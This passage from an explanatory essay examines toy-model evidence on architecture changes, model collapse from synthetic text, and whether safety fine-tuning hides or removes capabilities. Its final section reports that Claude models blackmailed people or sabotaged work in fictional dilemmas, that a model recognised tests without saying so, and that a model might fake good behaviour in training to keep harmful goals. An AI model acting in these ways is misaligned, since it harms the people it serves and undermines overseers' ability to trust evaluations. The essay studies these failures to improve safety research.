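In real pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit for standard transformers was too small to distinguish from random variation. Allen-Zhu then ran much larger tests, with these results:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks, without and with | MMLU, without and with | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7, 58.9 | 44.5, 47.0 | 25% |
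| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7, 58.7 | 45.5, 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3, 63.8 | 53.2, 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much sooner the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each model trained at two learning rates, and in every row the worse run with Canon layers beat the better run without them on the 13-benchmark average. These are good controls, except that the models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison tests the two changes together.

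The synthetic tasks led to a more specific prediction about linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. Canon layers should help gated linear attention (GLA), the simplest design, more than Gated DeltaNet, and should help Mamba2 least. With Canon layers, GLA should also catch up with Gated DeltaNet.

GLA did catch up, coming within 0.3 points on the benchmark average at every size, though Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. The gains followed the predicted order at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters but not at 3 billion, where Mamba2 gained 1.2 points, as much as GLA and more than Gated DeltaNet. Training loss followed the predicted order at all three sizes. GLA's saving in tokens shrank from 62% in the smallest model to 24% in the largest, so it may shrink further in bigger models.

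The prediction for transformers was public in May 2025, before the large models were released that July. The timing is less clear for the linear models because Allen-Zhu added Gated DeltaNet to the synthetic experiments in a later version of the paper.

The biggest effect in the toy, longer chains of reasoning, remains unconfirmed in large models. Allen-Zhu told the large models the birth years of three people and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, then asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

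Allen-Zhu nevertheless considers the synthetic tasks better for comparing architectures. That may be right, but a difference seen only in the toy is still a prediction about real models. The toy also did not predict the size of any benefit; the saving of about 30% was discovered in the large experiments.

Both studies are by the same author. Other developers have since added short-range mixing at some of the same points in two much larger models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion). This suggests that they found it worthwhile, but an independent replication would need to compare matched models with and without the layers.

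### Why copies of copies lose rare words

Other toy models reveal risks in real training. As AI-written text spreads across the web, new models will train on the output of old ones. Shumailov and colleagues formalised this danger in 2023 as "model collapse", and even a model that only counts words can show it.

Suppose a word makes up a fraction p of real text. The first model estimates p by counting the word in n tokens of real text, the second by counting it in n tokens written by the first, and so on.

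1. Each count is right on average but has a sampling error with variance p(1 − p)/n.
2. Each model copies its predecessor's error and adds its own. After t rounds, the variance is about t times as large, as long as t is much smaller than n.
3. If the word happens to be missing from one sample, its estimated frequency becomes zero, and no later model can write it.

Rare words disappear first. A word that occurs once per 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The chance that it is permanently lost is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. If p is a word's estimated frequency and n is the sample size, p(1 − p) is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round, so eventually only one word is left. Repeatedly refitting a bell curve to its own samples by maximum likelihood shrinks its variance by the same factor on average.

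Keeping real data changes the outcome. If a fraction a of each new training set is fresh real text, only a share 1 − a of the old error survives each round. The variance then levels off at about

p(1 − p)/n × 1/(1 − (1 − a)²).

If a = 1/3, that is 1.8 times the variance after a single round. A lost word can also come back, because the real text still contains it.

Another option is to keep the original text and every later sample in one growing pool. The t-th sample then makes up only 1/t of the pool, so it adds only 1/t² as much variance as the first. The total can never exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. For samples of 1,000 tokens, the variance compares as follows, with the first round set to 1:

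| Rounds | Only the previous model's text | One third fresh real text | All earlier text kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 95 | 1.80 | 1.63 |

The collapse therefore depends on discarding the real text. Synthetic text alone does not cause it.

### Rephrased web pages and invented textbooks

Later theoretical work made stronger claims, including that a single round of training on synthetic text can do serious damage and that even 1% synthetic text in the training data can cause collapse. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested single-round training on more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens.

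They used a 7-billion-parameter model to write two kinds of text. One was rephrased versions of real web pages, either in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters, written from keywords or outlines based on web pages. They then measured loss on Wikipedia and 14 other kinds of English text.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
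| Rephrased pages only | about the same |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | same loss 5 to 10 times sooner, with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | worse at first, better after about 20 billion tokens |

These results are for models with a billion parameters. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedic rephrasing was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale.

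The results from rephrased text contradict the strong claims because rephrasing breaks the toy's assumption that everything in a new sample comes from the previous model. A model that rephrases a real page can carry over names, facts and unusual topics, even if it would never have produced them unprompted. The invented textbooks fit the assumption better, because almost all of their content comes from the generating model, and their results look more like collapse.

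The toy also counts any departure from the original text as an error, but rewriting unfiltered web pages can make them better training material by removing clutter. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text did have a slightly narrower range of words than web text, as the toy predicts. However, training on web text, which had the widest range of words and matched the test text most closely, still gave worse results than training on the best mixtures, so other effects outweighed the narrowing.

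Part of the benefit may come from the weak baseline, since rephrasing would have less to clean up in carefully filtered web pages. Stronger training sets also use rewriting. Nemotron-CC, the dataset used in the large tests of Canon layers, combines filtering with rewriting by LLMs, which Allen-Zhu describes as an application of the biography experiments' advice. Nvidia reported that 8-billion-parameter models trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 points higher on average than models trained on DCLM, a heavily filtered dataset without rewriting, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

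The textbook results don't clearly prove collapse either, because textbooks differ in style and vocabulary from most of the test text, which would raise the loss even if no rare words had disappeared. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, they estimated a lower irreducible loss for textbooks alone than for web text alone. If that extrapolation is right, textbooks slow learning at realistic scales without setting a worse final limit.

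All of this concerns one round, but the toy mainly predicts how errors build up over many. Researchers could test this prediction by having each new model rephrase the previous model's pages, with and without the originals in the training set, and tracking the loss on rare words. If they keep the originals, the damage should level off within a few rounds, as it does in the toy.

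## Applying the checks to a claim about safety training

Canon layers and rephrased web pages help a model learn, whereas safety training often has to stop a model from doing something it has already learned. Developers rely heavily on fine-tuning for this, and toy experiments suggest that fine-tuning hides an old capability without removing it. If that is true of LLMs, an assistant that behaves well in every test could still misbehave in a situation its developers didn't test.

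The claim combines three ideas: that the capability persists inside the model, that the old behaviour can return, and that good behaviour learned in one setting doesn't carry over to others. One can be true without the others. For example, a chemistry teacher knows which substances are poisonous but still wouldn't help a poisoner.

### Does the toy show the effect? Passed, for gentle fine-tuning

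In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-million-parameter model on 250-letter strings from a PCFG. Markers before each string specified a task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 letters. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps only on counting b's. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was a tenth or a hundredth of its average in pretraining.

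In the most revealing runs, only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining were about b, and every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore answer questions about b by counting a and adding one. It answered them well only on strings that fitted this pattern, and its accuracy on questions about a collapsed. From its answers alone, it appeared to have lost the ability to count a.

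Measurements inside the model suggested that its ability to count a's had survived fine-tuning. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the internal vectors, though less well after fine-tuning at the higher learning rate. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call the small computation that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper".

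They also reversed the fine-tuning by training the model on questions about *a* again, and counted the steps until its accuracy was perfect. The control was a model that had learned to count *b* but had never counted *a*.

| Model | Steps to count a perfectly |
| --- | --- |
| 10 or 30% of pretraining counts were of b | 100 to 1,000 |
| 0.1% of pretraining counts were of b | about 3,000 |
| Control, never counted a | about 4,500, at the higher learning rate only |

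The first row shows a large reduction in steps. The reduction in the second is smaller, with 3,000 steps only a third fewer than the control needed. The fine-tuned models could also relearn at the lower learning rate, which the control could not, so the step counts somewhat understate the difference.

Training the model to give wrong answers didn't remove the skill either. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to report the number of b's whenever a question asked about a's, and they could reverse the change about as quickly as before.

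In a second set of models, a compiler wrote the counting program directly into the weights, so the capability was known to be present before fine-tuning. It was still recoverable after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but a rate of 0.1 destroyed it. The toy models therefore support the claim for gentle fine-tuning, but they also show that more aggressive fine-tuning can remove a capability.

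### Did anyone measure the inputs? Failed

The table shows that the share of questions about b in the pretraining data affected how far the old skill seemed to disappear and how fast it came back. Jain and colleagues chose that share, the one-letter pattern and the learning rates themselves.

Developers know their own learning rates, but nobody has measured the toy model's other inputs for a behaviour that safety training is meant to suppress. Measuring them would mean estimating how often the pretraining text shows, for example, an AI deceiving its users, and how often it shows an AI being honest with them. Without those figures, the toy model can't predict how much of a real behaviour will survive safety training.

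### Do rival explanations predict something different? Partly passed

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned toy model relearned the counting skill faster than the control. This is evidence that fine-tuning had not removed the skill, because a model that had lost it should have relearned it as slowly as the control.

It is harder to tell different kinds of covering apart. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from the Bayesian account of prompts, in which a model weighs evidence about which source is producing the text. Suppose a prompt contains n examples from one source. The probability that the model gives to the next example from that source is then

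(ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)).

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the source, P₊ is the probability the model gives to an example once it gives the source a probability of 1, and ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from each example.

As n grows, the result approaches P₊ if P₊ is larger than P₋. Fine-tuning that lowers only ρ₊ therefore delays the old behaviour without changing its final level. Fine-tuning that lowers P₊ also reduces the final level, which is closer to removing the behaviour.

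Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on five hidden Markov models (HMMs), then fine-tuned them to favour one. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the transformers' prior over the HMMs. DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, changed more of what the transformers had learned about every HMM, including the favoured one. So even in toy models, whether training hides or removes a behaviour depends on the method and the amount of training.

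Two other curves fit about as well as the formula. On seven instruction-tuned LLMs, the formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. So Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that LLMs are Bayesian. But the more important conclusion, that the final level stays high, doesn't depend much on Bayes' rule, because a logistic curve has a final level too.

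The Bayesian account also treats fine-tuning and examples in a prompt as two ways of changing the same beliefs. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught languages generated by PCFGs to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using the same strings for both methods. They then tested whether each model gave higher probability to new strings from the language than to strings with one error.

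Fine-tuning outperformed prompting on the language being taught. When fine-tuned on enough strings, every model scored close to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. The losses of the two methods on the same strings were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to weaken as the models saw more examples. Fine-tuning and prompting therefore seem to produce similar results early in learning and different ones later, so a formula that treats them as interchangeable is at best an approximation.

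These models were learning something new, and none had been instruction-tuned. The experiment says little about whether training can suppress an old behaviour.

### Did the prediction come first? Untested in LLMs

Jain and colleagues tried their idea on a new case in the same paper. They trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories to write stories with requested features, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One method removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data. A stricter method also added requests for a twist followed by stories without one. The control model's training data had never included a story with a twist.

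They then trained each model on stories with twists and had a classifier count how many of its own stories contained one.

| Steps of retraining | Twists removed from data | Stricter method | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 81% | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, but the control caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

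Explaining the return of suppressed behaviour in real LLMs is a postdiction, because people had already seen safety-trained assistants misbehave under unusual prompts. Forecasting how much would return, and when, would be a proper test. Arora and colleagues made such forecasts for their HMM toy by fitting each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the best rival. For real LLMs, they report how well the formulas fit the curves, which is easier than forecasting them.

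### Is the mechanism present in real models? Passed for stored knowledge, untested for the wrapper

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the estimated prior for unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour could still return as evidence for it accumulated in the context. Their toy model showed the same pattern after light fine-tuning. However, they compared only one pair of Llama models, and they inferred the prior from outputs without examining the models' internals.

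Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied the internals of a deployed assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the prompt signalled a harmful purpose. The researchers traced the drop to the model's internal response to the harmful context and could recover most of the right answers, so the knowledge was still in the model.

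They describe the work as preliminary. The experiment also shows a kind of persistence that developers want, since an assistant that lost the knowledge would fail on harmless questions too. They didn't compare the assistant with its base model, so the experiment can't show what fine-tuning added.

Nobody has shown that safety training in a large LLM amounts to a wrapper as small as 15 neurons. Pruning might miss such a wrapper, because other parts of a network can compensate for a removed component (the Hydra effect).

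### Does changing real training have the predicted effect? The strong version failed

If fine-tuning leaves pretrained tendencies in place, developers should get better results by changing those tendencies first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. This well-controlled result fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on a model's existing tendencies.

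In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view while studying why older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools. They suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction, about how AIs behave.

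To test this, they trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good outputs.

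Their fine-tuning experiments are harder to reconcile with the toys. They compared several datasets by how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the dilemmas.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
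| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results, even though giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with tools.

This contradicts what the formal languages suggest about how far fine-tuning generalises. Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five grammar rules and found that fine-tuning carried over well only to the nearest language. By that logic, the similar dilemmas should have worked best, yet training on the advice data achieved the same score with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens and did better in the audits. Perhaps the model learned reasons from the advice that apply in many situations, whereas a grammar contains no reasons to learn. The content of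 the advice also mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

Other evidence on how far safety training generalizes is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, because Chen and colleagues selected the best of many methods for problems that are easy to measure, while Lindsey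 was describing what often happens in practice.

The strong version of the claim, that fine-tuning changes behaviour only in situations like those it trains on, is false for at least some data. The weaker version, that the old tendency is still present but hidden, is still open because Kutasov and colleagues measured how often models misbehaved but didn't test how easily further training could bring the misbehaviour back.

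### How large are the models? Untested at the frontier

The toy models of fine-tuning have between 3 million and about 114 million parameters. Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to LLMs with up to 405 billion parameters, but they compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version only for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

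Arora and colleagues' larger toy transformers needed more fine-tuning before an unwanted HMM stopped returning. If LLMs follow the same trend, a fixed amount of safety training will suppress unwanted behaviour less as models grow. Researchers could test this by giving every size in an open model family the same fine-tuning.

### What the toys leave out

Of the things the toy models leave out, reinforcement learning is the most likely to reverse the conclusion about persistence. The toy models used gentle fine-tuning, and Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave knowledge intact because it uses much less computing power than pretraining. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning than when Jain and colleagues ran their experiments. It might overwrite old tendencies, as the high learning rate did in the compiled models, or strengthen them if the rewards favour cheating.

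A model that counts letters has no goals, and this could reverse the practical conclusion for LLMs. If training can change an LLM's goals, that one change could improve its behaviour in many situations while leaving every dangerous capability intact, and their persistence would matter much less. On the other hand, an LLM with harmful goals might behave well during training to keep them, which no counting model would do.

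A model's knowledge that it is being tested affects the evidence from real models more than it affects the toys. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the internal vectors of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If such a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, a misbehaviour rate of 1% in tests could mean that training has changed its tendencies or that it has learned to recognise tests. Lower rates after training would then be weaker evidence against the toy's conclusion than they appear.

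### Why a toy is still useful here

Nobody can be sure that a dangerous capability has gone from a real LLM, because a failure to find it may only mean that the search was poor. In toy models, researchers know whether a skill is present because they can compile it into the weights or leave it out of pretraining altogether. The skill can also be harmless, so they can publish every detail. Training the control model on text without plot twists took little compute, but the equivalent for a frontier LLM would require pretraining a second one on filtered text.

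This makes toy models well suited to testing auditing methods. Before relying on a probe or a retraining test to show that an LLM has lost a capability, auditors could try it on toy models where the capability is intact, covered or absent. If the method can't tell these cases apart, auditors shouldn't rely on it for an LLM. Passing wouldn't be sufficient, since a large model could hide a capability in ways that a small one can't.

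The same approach could address the biggest gap in the evidence. Researchers could pretrain two open billion-parameter models, one with a harmless skill in its training text and one without. They would suppress the skill in copies of the first model, using supervised fine-tuning in some and increasing amounts of reinforcement learning in others, then count the steps each copy needed to relearn the skill and the steps the second model needed to learn it. If the heavily trained copies needed as many steps as the second model, that would show that enough reinforcement learning can remove a capability. If they still relearned the skill much faster, the toy model's conclusion would hold despite its most serious omission.
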